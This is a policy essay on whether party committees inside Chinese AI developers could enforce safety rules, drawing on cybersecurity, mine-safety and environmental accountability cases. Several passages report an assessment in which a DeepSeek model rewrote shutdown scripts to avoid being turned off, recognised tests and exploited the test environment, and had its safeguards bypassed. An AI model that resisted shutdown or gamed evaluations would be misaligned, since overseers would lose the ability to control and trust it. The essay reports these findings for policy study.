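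The rules at Harbin Engineering University (2023) follow the national model closely. The party committee has the main responsibility, the party secretary is the first responsible person, and the university leader in charge of cybersecurity is directly responsible. Other leaders answer for the departments they oversee. Xihua University (2022), in Sichuan, makes the president a first responsible person alongside the party secretary. It also includes cybersecurity check results in its leaders' overall evaluations, so a weak record could harm a leader's career even without a major incident.

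Universities could write similar rules for AI research without creating new institutions. They already have a party committee with authority over the whole university, a named leader responsible for each duty, and an annual evaluation. State firms have the same structure and often write cybersecurity rules of this kind.

The measures do not clearly cover private firms. They apply to committees responsible for a "region" or "department", which hardly describes the party committee at NetEase or ByteDance. The first trigger does mention large platforms, most of which are private in China. If attackers spread political messages through Douyin, the party could punish the officials who supervise ByteDance. That risk would give those officials a personal reason to press the company on security, but they would do so as regulators. Nothing in the measures requires the company's own party secretary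 to help them.

### Penalties on record

Few published cases, if any, cite the 2017 measures as the reason for punishing an official, perhaps because the party keeps many disciplinary decisions internal. The best-documented penalties come from the police, who enforce state law on network security.

One of these cases resembles what the measures are meant to achieve. In January 2026 police in Nanchang, the capital of Jiangxi province, found that a credit centre's text-message system was sending advertisements for illegal gambling. Criminals had exploited a weakness in the centre's mini-program, a small app that runs inside a larger one, to send more than 140,000 messages to over 70,000 phone numbers. The rules required the centre to activate its emergency plan and report the incident to the authorities, but it did neither. The police penalised both the centre and the managers in charge, according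 to the Ministry of Public Security's *公安机关深入开展“护网—2026”专项工作* (2026) ("Police press ahead with the 'Protect the Network 2026' campaign").

The case shows that the authorities sometimes punish individuals for failing to report an incident. But the ministry does not mention party discipline or the size of the penalty. In most of the other nine cases it published, the police punished only the organisation.

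In the 2026 campaign, the ministry counted 38,000 administrative cases over failures to protect networks, data or personal information. None of the ten examples it gave began with an organisation reporting its own failure. The police usually found the problem themselves or heard about it from another government department. A system that relied on party secretaries to report on themselves would probably have missed most of these cases.

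Most faults were also easy for an outside inspector to recognise. Zhang Bingyan's *网络安全防护没有“边角地带”* ("Cybersecurity has no 'fringe areas'", 2026), a *People's Daily* commentary, blames three other failures on lax management and wishful thinking. Hospital staff had copied more than a thousand internal records to a poorly protected computer. One company had left its visitor register unprotected, and another had forgotten to switch off a test server, which hackers then used for crime. By November the police and other departments had carried out more than 9,700 checks that year.

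The usual penalties are small. In November 2026 police in Fujian province gave two companies a warning and a deadline to correct their faults. One had such incomplete security rules that unauthorised people might have been able to reach its core equipment. The other had launched a warehouse system without a risk assessment. The police could also have fined the first company 10,000 to 50,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $7,000), according to the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau in *网警依法查处2起不履行安全保护义务案* (2026) ("Cyber police handle two cases of failure to perform security duties"). Under the same article of the law, managers personally face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan only if the company refuses to correct the fault or the fault leads to harm.

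The amended Cybersecurity Law is tougher on serious failures. It made large data leaks a separate ground for punishment. It also raised the maximum fine for operators of critical infrastructure from 1 million to 10 million yuan, according to Fang Yu's *看网络安全法的变与不变* ("What has changed in the Cybersecurity Law and what has not"). The amendment did not write the 2017 measures into law.

### The Shanghai police database

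In mid-2022 an anonymous seller on a hacking forum offered more than 23 terabytes of data for ten bitcoins, then worth about $200,000. The seller said the files came from the Shanghai police and covered a billion Chinese residents. They included names, addresses, identity numbers and police case records. Nobody has confirmed the total, but American journalists phoned people listed in a sample, and several confirmed the details. Security researchers found that anyone who knew the web address could have reached the database since at least April 2021.

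By then, the 2017 measures had been in force for almost five years. A leak of personal information on this scale clearly met the third trigger, whether or not officials responded quickly. Yet Shanghai's authorities never publicly confirmed the breach, censors removed discussion of it from social media, and no official is publicly known to have lost their position over it.

The party may have punished someone in private, but officials elsewhere would have learned little from that unless they received an internal notice. The breach also happened in an organisation that inspects other people's cybersecurity, the kind least likely to receive a strict inspection itself.

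One breach is not enough to judge the whole system, since the measures may have prevented others that nobody heard of. But it does show why breaches are much harder to count than fatal accidents. Someone who copies a database leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice for a year.

### Shared responsibility for accidents at work

For years the party punished government leaders for accidents more readily than it punished party secretaries. In September 2008 a dam holding mining waste collapsed in Xiangfen county, Shanxi province, and killed more than 250 people. The provincial governor resigned and a vice-governor lost his post, but the provincial party secretary, who outranked them both, stayed in office.

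In 2013, after a series of deadly fires and explosions, Xi began to promote a different principle, "party and government share responsibility" (党政同责). It makes a party secretary answer for safety along with the mayor or governor. "One post, double duty" here means every leader also handles safety within their own portfolio. An official in charge of industry, for example, is responsible for factory safety as well as output.

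In April 2018 the party and the government issued provisions applying these principles to local leaders. The top party and government officials in an area both bear primary responsibility for workplace safety there. The deputy who handles safety in the local government should in principle also sit on the party's standing committee, which makes the main decisions. Leaders face punishment if they obstruct inspections or are partly to blame for a late, false or concealed accident report.

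Under the provisions, a leader whom investigators hold responsible for an accident also cannot receive a promotion or an award for a set period. After the most serious accidents, the party can punish a leader who has since moved to another job or retired. Without this rule, leaders could avoid punishment by leaving a post, which local leaders often do after only a few years.

Provinces have added their own details. Fujian's *福建省党政领导干部安全生产责任制实施细则* ("Detailed rules on party and government leaders' responsibility for workplace safety") covers provincial, city and county leaders and the heads of party and government departments. Townships and the managers of industrial parks follow the same rules by analogy. The rules provide for inspections, evaluations, rewards and penalties, with some tolerance for honest mistakes.

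None of these officials works inside a private mine or factory. The Work Safety Law makes the principal manager of such a company the first person responsible for safety, whether or not that manager belongs to the party. The system therefore puts pressure on a private firm through its manager and the local leaders who supervise it, and gives the firm's party branch no special role.

The seriousness of an accident also determines who investigates it. County governments normally investigate accidents with one or two deaths, city governments those with three to nine, provincial governments those with ten to 29, and the central government those with 30 or more. The investigators are therefore more independent for the worst accidents, but local officials also have a strong reason to report nine deaths instead of ten.

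Floods in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, showed that local officials may be tempted to conceal casualties and may be punished if they do. The floods left 380 people in the city dead or missing in July 2021. A central government team found that Zhengzhou had concealed 139 of these cases at various stages. The city's party secretary, Xu Liyi, lost his post and received a serious warning from the party. Local leaders answer for floods and workplace accidents in similar ways. In this case, it took investigators from Beijing to establish the true number of dead and missing.

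### The death ceilings

Long before the 2018 provisions, China had tried linking promotion directly to the number of deaths. In 2004 the government began to set a national target for reducing accidental deaths and divide it among the provinces, giving each an annual maximum that became known as a "death ceiling". If deaths exceeded the ceiling, the officials responsible could lose their chance of promotion.

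The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied the results in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017). In an interview about the programme with the American Economic Association, *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), Fisman said the risk of dying at work in China had been more than ten times as high as in the United States or England. Before the programme, officials' promotions had depended largely on economic growth.

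In Fisman's example, a province might have a ceiling of 1,300 workplace deaths. Its leaders' careers would not suffer at 1,300 deaths, but at 1,301 they would probably not be promoted. A single death could matter a great deal to them while barely changing how safe the province was.

For several categories of accident, Fisman and Wang divided the number of deaths each province reported by its ceiling, so a ratio of 1 or less meant the province had met its target. If officials had reported honestly, the ratios should have been spread fairly smoothly on both sides of 1, because even a careful province could exceed its ceiling through bad luck, such as a bus crash on 30 December. Instead, many ratios were exactly 1 or just below, and the number dropped sharply immediately above 1.

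The timing was also suspicious. The data had no such break at the end of the third quarter, so the adjustment must have come in the last months of the year. Some of it may have reflected fewer deaths, since officials close to the ceiling in November could have closed dangerous mines until January. But closing mines reduces the risk of deaths without fixing their exact number, so it cannot easily explain why so many provinces stopped right at the limit.

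Fisman thinks officials found some way to "fudge the numbers", perhaps by changing how they classified a death, but he does not argue that they hid bodies. Critics of China's mining statistics have described several ways to lower the count, such as recording an accident as a natural disaster or leaving out workers employed by subcontractors.

Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012, roughly what the ceilings required. The cluster at the ceiling does not show how much of this decline was real, because a province that reported 1,300 deaths might have had 1,305 or 1,600. But false reporting is unlikely to explain the whole decline. The ceilings kept falling, so provinces with no real improvement would have had to hide more deaths every year, reaching nearly half of all deaths by 2012.

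Some provinces went further than the national programme and wrote safety targets into their own rules for promoting officials. Reported deaths fell more in these provinces than elsewhere. The incentive may have improved safety, but it also gave officials there more reason to report false figures.

Fisman and Wang also looked for evidence that officials reported extra deaths once their province was safely below its ceiling, and found none. Officials had a reason to inflate the count, because one year's deaths influenced the next year's ceiling, and a province that improved quickly could expect a stricter one.

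Fisman advises considering in advance how officials will respond to a target, including how they might manipulate it, but he did not call for an end to such incentives. He warned that if officials could adjust something as definite as a death count, other measures would be even easier to manipulate. The number of failed safety tests at an AI laboratory would be one such measure, because the laboratory can choose which tests to run.

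### Officials who protected dangerous mines

A local leader who wants fewer deaths may also want more coal, because mines bring taxes and jobs, and some officials have held secret shares in them. *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie 2011) presents a simple model of this conflict. In the model, a mine can use a safe method or a dangerous one that earns more. The central government wants the safe method but cannot easily see which one the mine uses. Local officials can see it, and the mine can share its extra profit with them in return for their silence.

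Jia and Nie used provincial data from 1995 to 2005 to test whether local officials were protecting coal mines. Beijing had given the provinces more control over coal mining from 1998 to 2000. If local officials were protecting mines, death rates should have been higher in those three years than in the more centralised years before and after.

*Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017) reports an increase in coal mine deaths under decentralization. The increase was larger where the responsible regulator came from the local area. Jia and Nie treat local origin as a sign that a secret deal would be easier to arrange, because the regulator would already know and trust the mine's owners.

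Three years in one country are not much evidence on their own. Coal prices were also low in those years, which could have led mines to spend less on safety. The comparison between regulators is more persuasive, because low prices affected mines under local and outside regulators alike. It still does not prove corruption, because a local regulator might go easy on a mine to protect neighbours' jobs, without taking bribes.

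*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) found a similar pattern among individual companies. The death rate among workers at politically connected firms was two to three times that at other firms. The pattern also held within the same firm over time, so it did not arise only because connected firms worked in more dangerous industries.

Their inspection data suggest how connections led to deaths. Connected firms received fewer reports of major safety violations than other firms in years without a fatal accident, but just as many in years with one. Inspectors seem to have overlooked faults at connected firms until someone died. Connections no longer protected a firm after that, but the penalty came too late to make these firms invest in safety.

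The safety gap between connected and unconnected firms was smaller in provinces where safety regulators' promotion depended on meeting safety targets, which gave them a reason to refuse well-connected bosses. This is better evidence that incentives improved safety than the fall in provincial totals, because it concerns how regulators treated particular firms.

Competition between officials could also weaken the effect of a target. Shi and Xi (2016), in *Neighborhood Effects in Bureaucracy*, found that a city's coal mine deaths tended to rise and fall with those of other cities in the same province, whose leaders compete for the same promotions. A mayor who only has to do better than rivals can do less about safety when the rivals' mines are also dangerous, but has to improve when those mines become safer. Beijing could use this competition by rewarding a few cities for improving, if it could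 tell real improvements from false ones.

Beijing reduced its dependence on local officials in 2000 by setting up a national coal mine safety administration, whose provincial offices answered to the national body and not to provincial governments. Its inspectors had less to lose than local officials if a mine closed. But they could visit only a limited number of mines and still needed local information.

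Some information about accidents came from informers. In January 2013, a flood killed four workers at the Jinyuan mine in Zhangye, a city in western Gansu province. The owners tried to conceal the accident, but a whistle-blower told the safety authorities. Radio Free Asia, citing Xinhua, reported that the authorities then punished 33 mining and government officials. Twenty were civil servants with supervisory duties, who lost their jobs or received disciplinary penalties.

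This was a severe response to an accident with four deaths, and it would have made other officials more afraid of joining a cover-up. The response also depended on one person's willingness to speak. Dozens of workers and relatives know when someone has died at a mine, but only a few researchers may know that an AI model failed a dangerous-capability test. Those researchers may have signed confidentiality agreements or own shares in the company.

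### How far coal mining became safer

China's official count of coal mine deaths fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to 316 in 2019, while output more than doubled. No plausible amount of false reporting could explain a fall this large. Tim Wright, a historian of China's coal industry, examined the official data in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* (2021) and concluded that safety had almost certainly improved remarkably since 2003.

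Wright has been more sceptical about individual years. Official figures show that miners' deaths per 100 million tonnes of coal fell by about a third in one year, from 56.4 in 2011 to 37 in 2012. He told Radio Free Asia that such a large improvement was hard to believe. His two judgements are compatible because officials can shift some deaths out of a bad year's total, but it is much harder to hide thousands of deaths every year for more than a decade.

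Scholars disagree more about why mining became safer. China grew richer, and miners who could find other work would no longer accept the same risks for the same pay. Profitable coal companies could afford better equipment. The government also closed thousands of small mines, which were usually the most dangerous, and large mechanised mines took over most production.

Wright accepts that economic development, the labour market and the industry's financial health played an important part, but he considers the state's commitment and policies central to the speed and size of the improvement. This is plausible, since many of the other causes would have worked more slowly without government pressure. His account does not show how much punishing local leaders contributed, because the government was also tightening inspections, setting death ceilings and closing small mines, which makes their workers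 safer even if the local party secretary has no interest in their safety.

Progress outside the mines was less complete. Work accidents still killed nearly 30,000 people in 2019, according to official figures in China Labour Bulletin's *Work safety*. The organisation, which campaigned for workers' rights from Hong Kong, says that Chinese workplaces had become safer over the previous decade, but that many employers still put productivity and profit well ahead of safety.

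### The August 2026 rules on environmental damage

The party is not publicly known to have revised the 2017 cybersecurity measures or the 2018 safety provisions in 2025 or 2026. In August 2026 it did revise a closely related set of rules from 2015, *党政领导干部生态环境损害责任追究办法* (2026) ("Measures on holding party and government leaders accountable for environmental damage"). The Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest decision-making group, approved the changes.

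The revised measures apply to leaders of local party committees and governments at county level and above, and to leaders of central departments. Party and government leaders again share responsibility. They remain answerable for life, which is useful because pollution may take years to harm anyone. The party can punish a local leader for a decision that breaks environmental law, even before anyone has measured the harm, or if the environment clearly deteriorates during the leader's term.

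The same measures apply by analogy to leaders of public institutions and of state firms, including their subsidiaries. If the party wrote a similar system for AI, it would cover the chairman of China Telecom and the party secretary of a public university. Private firms are not on the list, so the system would not cover DeepSeek's founder or any party secretary the company has, but it would cover the local officials who promote the company.

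## Comparing the cases: could party committees enforce AI safety rules?

China could try to enforce AI safety rules from inside the developers, through their own party organisations. For this to work, five things would have to be true of a developer:

1. It has a party committee, or at least a branch.
2. The committee can find out what the safety tests showed.
3. Its members understand the results.
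4. They can stop a release or have someone punished.
5. The party bodies above them want the rule enforced.

Each case has some merit. Any workplace with three or more party members has to form a party organisation, and AI companies hire many graduates, some of whom are members. An engineer who belongs to the party could tell the committee about a bad test result and explain it. The committee could discipline members who hid the result, or alert a higher party body. Xi has also said that AI must always remain under human control.

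But the plan fails if even one of the five is false. A committee that knows about a dangerous model and could stop it will do nothing if its superiors care only about growth.

### How four kinds of developer compare

The grades in this table are judgements from the cases of China Telecom, NetEase, CVTE, ByteDance, the three start-ups and the research institutes.

| Condition | State firm | Large private firm | Start-up | Institute |
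|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party organisation is present | Strong | Strong | Medium: probably a branch | Strong at public institutes, medium at others |
| It can obtain the facts | Medium: its members run the firm but rely on the AI team's reports | Medium to weak: depends on which jobs its members hold | Weak: the founder decides whom to tell | Medium: it would notice a large training run but not a small project |
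| It understands them | Weak: most members come from telecommunications | Weak on biology, strong on political content | Unknown | Strong where researchers are branch secretaries, but they may be judging their own work |
| It can stop a decision or have someone punished | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong at public universities, unclear at Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI |
| Its superiors want the rule enforced | Weak so far: they want more AI | Weak so far: they press hardest on content | Weak so far: cities want growth and some own shares | Weak so far: they reward prestige and funding |

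Party committees in state firms and public universities come closest to being able to enforce AI safety rules, because they can overrule the people who build the model. Large private firms have well-organised committees without that power. In a start-up, the party organisation may have neither the power nor the information needed to enforce the rules.

The bottom row could change fastest, because one decision in Beijing would affect every developer. For now the signs are mixed. According to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, while Americans debate whether it could threaten humanity. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes safety as a potential priority for China, but one secondary to economic growth.

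In its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, makes promoting innovation the first priority. But in the preface it also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and says people should watch whether the technology moves beyond their ability to predict and control it.

Enforcement has mostly followed older concerns. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this year's tougher enforcement to labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, a *Wall Street Journal* report (Woo, 2025), traces the strict rules on chatbots to a fear that AI could destabilise society and threaten the party.

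In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the policy analyst Matt Sheehan writes that the Cyberspace Administration has gradually widened its attention over about two years from political content to cyberattacks, psychological harm and AI agents. TC260 also has a new working group on AI safety, which he expects to become important in how the state handles frontier risks. The Cyberspace Administration is also close to the top leadership. According to Sheehan, Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, has taken over from Xi as chair of the party commission the agency serves.

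### An invented example: a failed test for biological weapons

Suppose Beijing adopts a rule on biological weapons. Before a developer offers a model to the public or publishes its weights (the numbers that let other people run it on their own computers), the model must pass a test of whether it helps people make such weapons. The developer must report any failure to the Cyberspace Administration within 72 hours. This rule and the events below are invented, but the organisations resemble real ones.

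At 10 a.m. on a Monday, an engineer finds that a new model has failed. The report is due by 10 a.m. on Thursday, and the company plans to release the model on Friday.

The first delay could happen anywhere. The engineer's manager calls the result preliminary and orders a second test, which takes until Wednesday night. The manager has broken no rule unless the 72 hours clearly start with the first failed test.

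Managers can find many reasons to dispute the results of real safety tests. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model often seemed to recognise certain standard tests as tests. It also tended to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment. A careful tester would want to rule out such problems before reporting a failure, but a manager who wanted to keep a release on schedule could also use them as an excuse to dismiss the result.

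**In a state firm** like China Telecom, the engineer tells the head of the AI institute, who tells the executive in charge. Both have argued for the model's budget, and either could hold the result back while the institute repeats the test. But if the chairman hears about the failure by Tuesday, the report will probably go out on time. He is also the party secretary, and hiding a failure that Beijing has ordered him to report could end his career. He can call the party committee together that evening and cancel the release. The engineer could also go to the head of the discipline team, who does not depend on the chairman. The report is most likely to stall before anyone on the party committee hears about the test.

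**In a large private firm** organised like NetEase, the engineer reports the result to the head of the model team, who tells the founder. The party secretary is a vice president who may work in another department and not hear about it. In a firm more like CVTE, the risk director sits on the party committee and probably finds out by Tuesday and argues for reporting the failure, but the chief executive decides. ByteDance also has a director appointed by the state, who could call a board meeting if someone told him. In any of these firms, the founder could hold up the report even if the whole party committee knew about it. The secretary could still phone the regulator, but might be fired for it.

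**In a start-up**, the founder may learn of a failed safety test within an hour. The report can't get lost between departments, so the founder decides whether to send it. If the company is about to list its shares, reporting a failure could cost the founder and most of the staff a fortune. The party branch secretary might be an administrator who never sees test results.

**At a public university**, a doctoral student runs the test and tells a professor, who understands the result at once. The professor wants to publish the model and a paper on Friday, and may believe that the rule is meant for companies. If the professor reports the failure to the university, its party committee can stop the publication. Otherwise, the committee may learn of it from the news, as SUSTech's leaders seem to have done with the gene-edited babies. At an institute like BAAI, the director would probably take the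 result to the council, and it is unclear whether the party organisation would have a say.

Requiring the testing team to send every result to the regulator at the same time as it informs its managers would do more to prevent these delays than a stronger party committee. Companies might respond by running unofficial tests first and holding the official one only when they expected to pass. Scores might also cluster just inside the pass mark, as reported deaths did under the death ceilings. Letting an inspector repeat the test without warning would make both tricks riskier.

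### DeepSeek's ethics committee

DeepSeek recently gave an internal body the job of deciding such cases, and it is not a party committee. On 3 December 2026 the company published a summary of its policy on four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. As Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports, DeepSeek puts each unreleased model in one of three tiers:

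- An L1 model is less capable in the risk area than the best models with published weights. DeepSeek can publish its weights after a safety assessment.
- An L2 model equals or beats those models but not the best ones that companies keep under their own control. It needs further analysis, measures to reduce the risks and stricter approval.
- An L3 model equals or beats the best models of any kind. DeepSeek can publish its weights only if the remaining risk is well below the company's red lines, and it must keep a written record of the decision.

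An AI Technology Ethics Committee must approve the publication of weights for L2 and L3 models. It has at least seven members, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The list does not include the party organisation. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary, but China's national measures on ethics review require an ethics committee to include outsiders.

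In the invented example, this committee could cancel Friday's release. Some of its members would understand the test and others would have the authority to act on it, a combination most party committees lack. But all its members work for DeepSeek, and the written record would stay inside the company unless a regulator asked for it.

Before DeepSeek publishes a model, it will test it without the filters that protect its online service, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek issues AI risk policy, with stricter review before it open-sources its strongest models"). This makes sense because people who download the weights do not get those filters.

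The tiers depend on what other companies have released, so if a rival published a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's next model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer.

This could matter for a model like DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Concordia AI found the August 2026 version less capable than the best open-weight models in every risk area it tested, which would seem to make it L1. Yet the model beat human baselines on some biological tests and might help users solve laboratory problems or interpret DNA and protein sequences. When testers tried to get around its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points on a 100-point scale.

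Liu Xiaojie, who reported on the policy for Yicai, doubts that companies will strictly keep safety promises they wrote themselves, especially when these conflict with profit. The best reply is that DeepSeek also paid for Concordia AI's assessment and gave up any right to change its findings, some of which are unflattering. But the assessed model was not at the frontier. A better test of the policy will come when DeepSeek's own committee first wants to hold back an L3 model.

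### Published views on the party's reach into AI companies

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic make the most direct claim for party organisations. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they write that Chinese law requires private companies to have a party apparatus, and that this gives the party-state "direct visibility" into AI companies' operations and technology and, perhaps increasingly, a say in them.

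Party organisations could plausibly give the party visibility into these companies. Members work throughout them, a higher party body could question those members, and outsiders would probably never know. But someone would have to ask the right engineer the right question. Scott Livingston's CSIS brief, one of the two sources cited for the claim, also cautions that the presence of a party organisation does not amount to control. There is no public case of a party organisation warning the state about a dangerous AI model.

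Hadfield and Clark are more convincing about regulators. They point out that Chinese officials can intervene directly in how companies develop AI, and have quickly turned general rules into detailed tests, such as the chatbot standard's question banks and pass rates. The Cyberspace Administration enforces that standard without using companies' party committees.

One objection to AI treaties with China is that Chinese regulators can't act independently. A treaty might require the national regulator to halt a training run or revoke a licence against the wishes of powerful leaders, but in China the regulator answers to those leaders. Local officials may also shield a company that brings growth and prestige. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. This changed only when the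 central government sent its own inspection teams.

Inspection teams from Beijing were stricter than local officials, even though they were no more independent of the party's leaders. This suggests that, for everyday enforcement, a regulator's independence from the company and the city that profits from it matters more than its independence from the party's leaders.

The objection is much stronger if the leaders themselves want an exception, such as for a model they consider vital to national security. A party committee could carry out a strict safety policy inside a laboratory, but it answers to the same leaders and would carry out an exemption just as faithfully.

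Sheehan also writes that real political power lies with the party, which exercises it through direct reporting lines or through party committees inside state organisations. He is describing ministries and agencies, where the party controls careers, so his point does not apply to a committee in a private company. For talks about mandatory testing, he would approach the Cyberspace Administration, which already has the power to demand a test. He describes the agency as focused on ideology and largely domestic. Its staff are used to policing content and may be slow to learn about biology or loss of control, but specialists can design the test for them.

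### Licences, testers, shareholders and data centres

A party committee is only one possible means of enforcing a safety rule, and the alternatives do not all have the same gaps.

**Licensing** is the simplest option. A public chatbot already needs a filing number, so officials could add a test for biological risks and refuse a number to any model that failed. The rule would apply equally to China Telecom and DeepSeek. It would miss models that a company uses only internally, unless the government required companies to file those too.

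Outside testers could supply the knowledge that both party officials and regulators lack. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private testing companies and require AI developers to hire one. In their biological weapons example, a panel of experts would license only testers whose methods gave "high confidence" that terrorists and other non-state groups or individuals could not use the model to make dangerous toxins. The panel would keep checking the testers' work and could revoke their licences.

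Testers may go easy on the companies that pay them. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which followed years of underfunded supervision. They accept that their scheme works only if the government is willing to punish bad testers.

Concordia AI's work for DeepSeek is a small example of outside testing. The two agreed the fee in advance, so it did not depend on the results. The testers could question the model and study its responses, but could not examine its inner workings. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution about this result because the model often seemed to identify the situation as a test.

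Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies says that China's new AI safety framework combines companies' self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators, according to 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework focuses on"). In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a data centre of the Cyberspace Administration, concedes that China still lacks regular professional testing of models' guardrails.

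The legal scholar Wen Yuheng argues in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance gets another upgrade") that regulators can use the framework to judge companies even though it is not binding. Companies may therefore start to follow it before the law requires it.

**State shareholders** can learn about plans early and vote on them, as the golden-share director can at ByteDance's subsidiary. But a shareholder's rights cover only the company it has invested in. A city fund that bought its shares for profit may also want the model released as soon as possible.

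**Control of data centres** would let the state stop a large training run without the developer's cooperation. The operator would not need to understand the model to cut off the computers. Planned legislation may give Beijing more legal power to do this. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that the legislation will cover computing power as well as data and algorithms. The reports give no timetable.

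But a data centre operator can see how much computing power a customer uses, not whether the customer's model failed a biological test. Once a developer has published a model's weights, shutting down its data centre no longer stops people from using the model, because others have copies.

The best way to enforce the invented rule would be to combine a licence that depends on a test by an outsider with unannounced inspections to catch companies that cheat. Control of data centres would be a useful backup if a company ignored an order to stop. A party committee could support this system, but it could not replace the licence or the tester.

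### What a committee could usefully do

Party committees are well suited to passing on orders. In a state firm or public university, the committee can discuss an instruction from Beijing, turn it into an internal rule and check that managers carry it out. This is less useful in a private company, where the Cyberspace Administration can summon the chief executive directly.

They could also make sure one named person is responsible for each test, much as the 2017 measures do for cybersecurity. That person would need the power to stop a release. In a company like NetEase, naming the party secretary would be a mistake, because the founder could overrule the secretary and leave them to take the blame.

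The committee's effect on internal reports is harder to predict. Under the party constitution, members can report wrongdoing to higher party bodies, up to the Central Committee. An engineer who is a party member and believes that managers are hiding a failed test could therefore report it outside the company without going to the press. A party secretary who took this right seriously could protect the engineer from dismissal, or at least make the dismissal awkward for managers.

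The same committee could also keep the engineer quiet. It could treat a warning to colleagues as a breach of discipline, or a leak that harms the company and the country. Something similar happened at the start of the Covid epidemic, after Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department of Wuhan Central Hospital, shared a patient's test report that mentioned a SARS coronavirus. She told the magazine *Renwu* in March 2020 that the hospital's supervision office, which handles staff discipline, had reprimanded her more harshly than ever before.

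The role of the hospital's party committee in this is unclear. But the case shows that an internal disciplinary body can stop a specialist's warning from spreading when its superiors fear bad news. A safety rule could reduce this risk by letting staff report directly to the national regulator and punishing anyone who retaliates.

Party committees are a poor choice for technical testing. To find out whether a model can help with a biological weapon, testers need to know biology and how to get around a model's safeguards. They also need to recognise when the model behaves differently because it has detected the test. A few members of a laboratory's party committee may have these skills, but they are likely to be the people who built the model. The committee's approval would then add a political endorsement to the developer's own opinion, which might make the result harder for others to question.

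### Whether foreign governments could trust the results

Foreign governments could observe almost none of the enforcement by party committees, so they would have trouble trusting it. Committees do not publish their minutes, and the party keeps many of its disciplinary decisions internal. If the Chinese government told American officials that party secretaries were making every AI company test its models for biological risks, the officials could not check the claim.

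They could, however, check some of the results. DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a foreign laboratory can download a model and run its own test. If the model failed badly, either China's test was too weak or someone had evaded it. If one model after another passed, this would be fair evidence that the rule was working for published models, whoever enforced it. But foreign testers could not do this with a model that a Chinese company kept for its own use, which could be its most capable.

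Many foreigners would distrust a Chinese rule from the start. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) warns against the common argument that China's AI regulations are meaningless because Xi and the party can disregard them, though it accepts that the argument has some basis in reality. The filing system supports Carnegie's position, since hundreds of companies follow a procedure that the party could suspend at any time. For a treaty, though, the exceptions matter most, because the party's leaders would be most tempted to set a rule aside for the model that most worried other countries.

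International inspectors could help enforce AI safety rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers four institutions, including an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. China already accepts the agency's inspections at some civilian nuclear sites, although it chooses which sites are eligible. AI would be harder to inspect because a company can copy a model's weights and still show inspectors the original, whereas missing uranium leaves a gap in the accounts.

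Hadfield and Clark suggest a looser arrangement, in which several governments license the same private testers. Each government could set its own goals and accept only the testers that met them, so the United States and China would not have to agree on a technical standard. Concordia AI took a first step towards recognition abroad in 2026, when the European AI Office chose it as one of 20 organisations to attend a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. But a tester based in Beijing might hesitate to announce that a national champion had failed, and China might not let a foreign tester examine an unreleased model.

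In May 2026 the United States and China agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Sheehan expects light coordination at most, without a deal in which each side acts because the other has promised to. He would start with ways to test models for dangers that cross borders. If the two governments agreed on a test for biological dangers, each could run it on the other's published models and compare the scores with those the developer reported.
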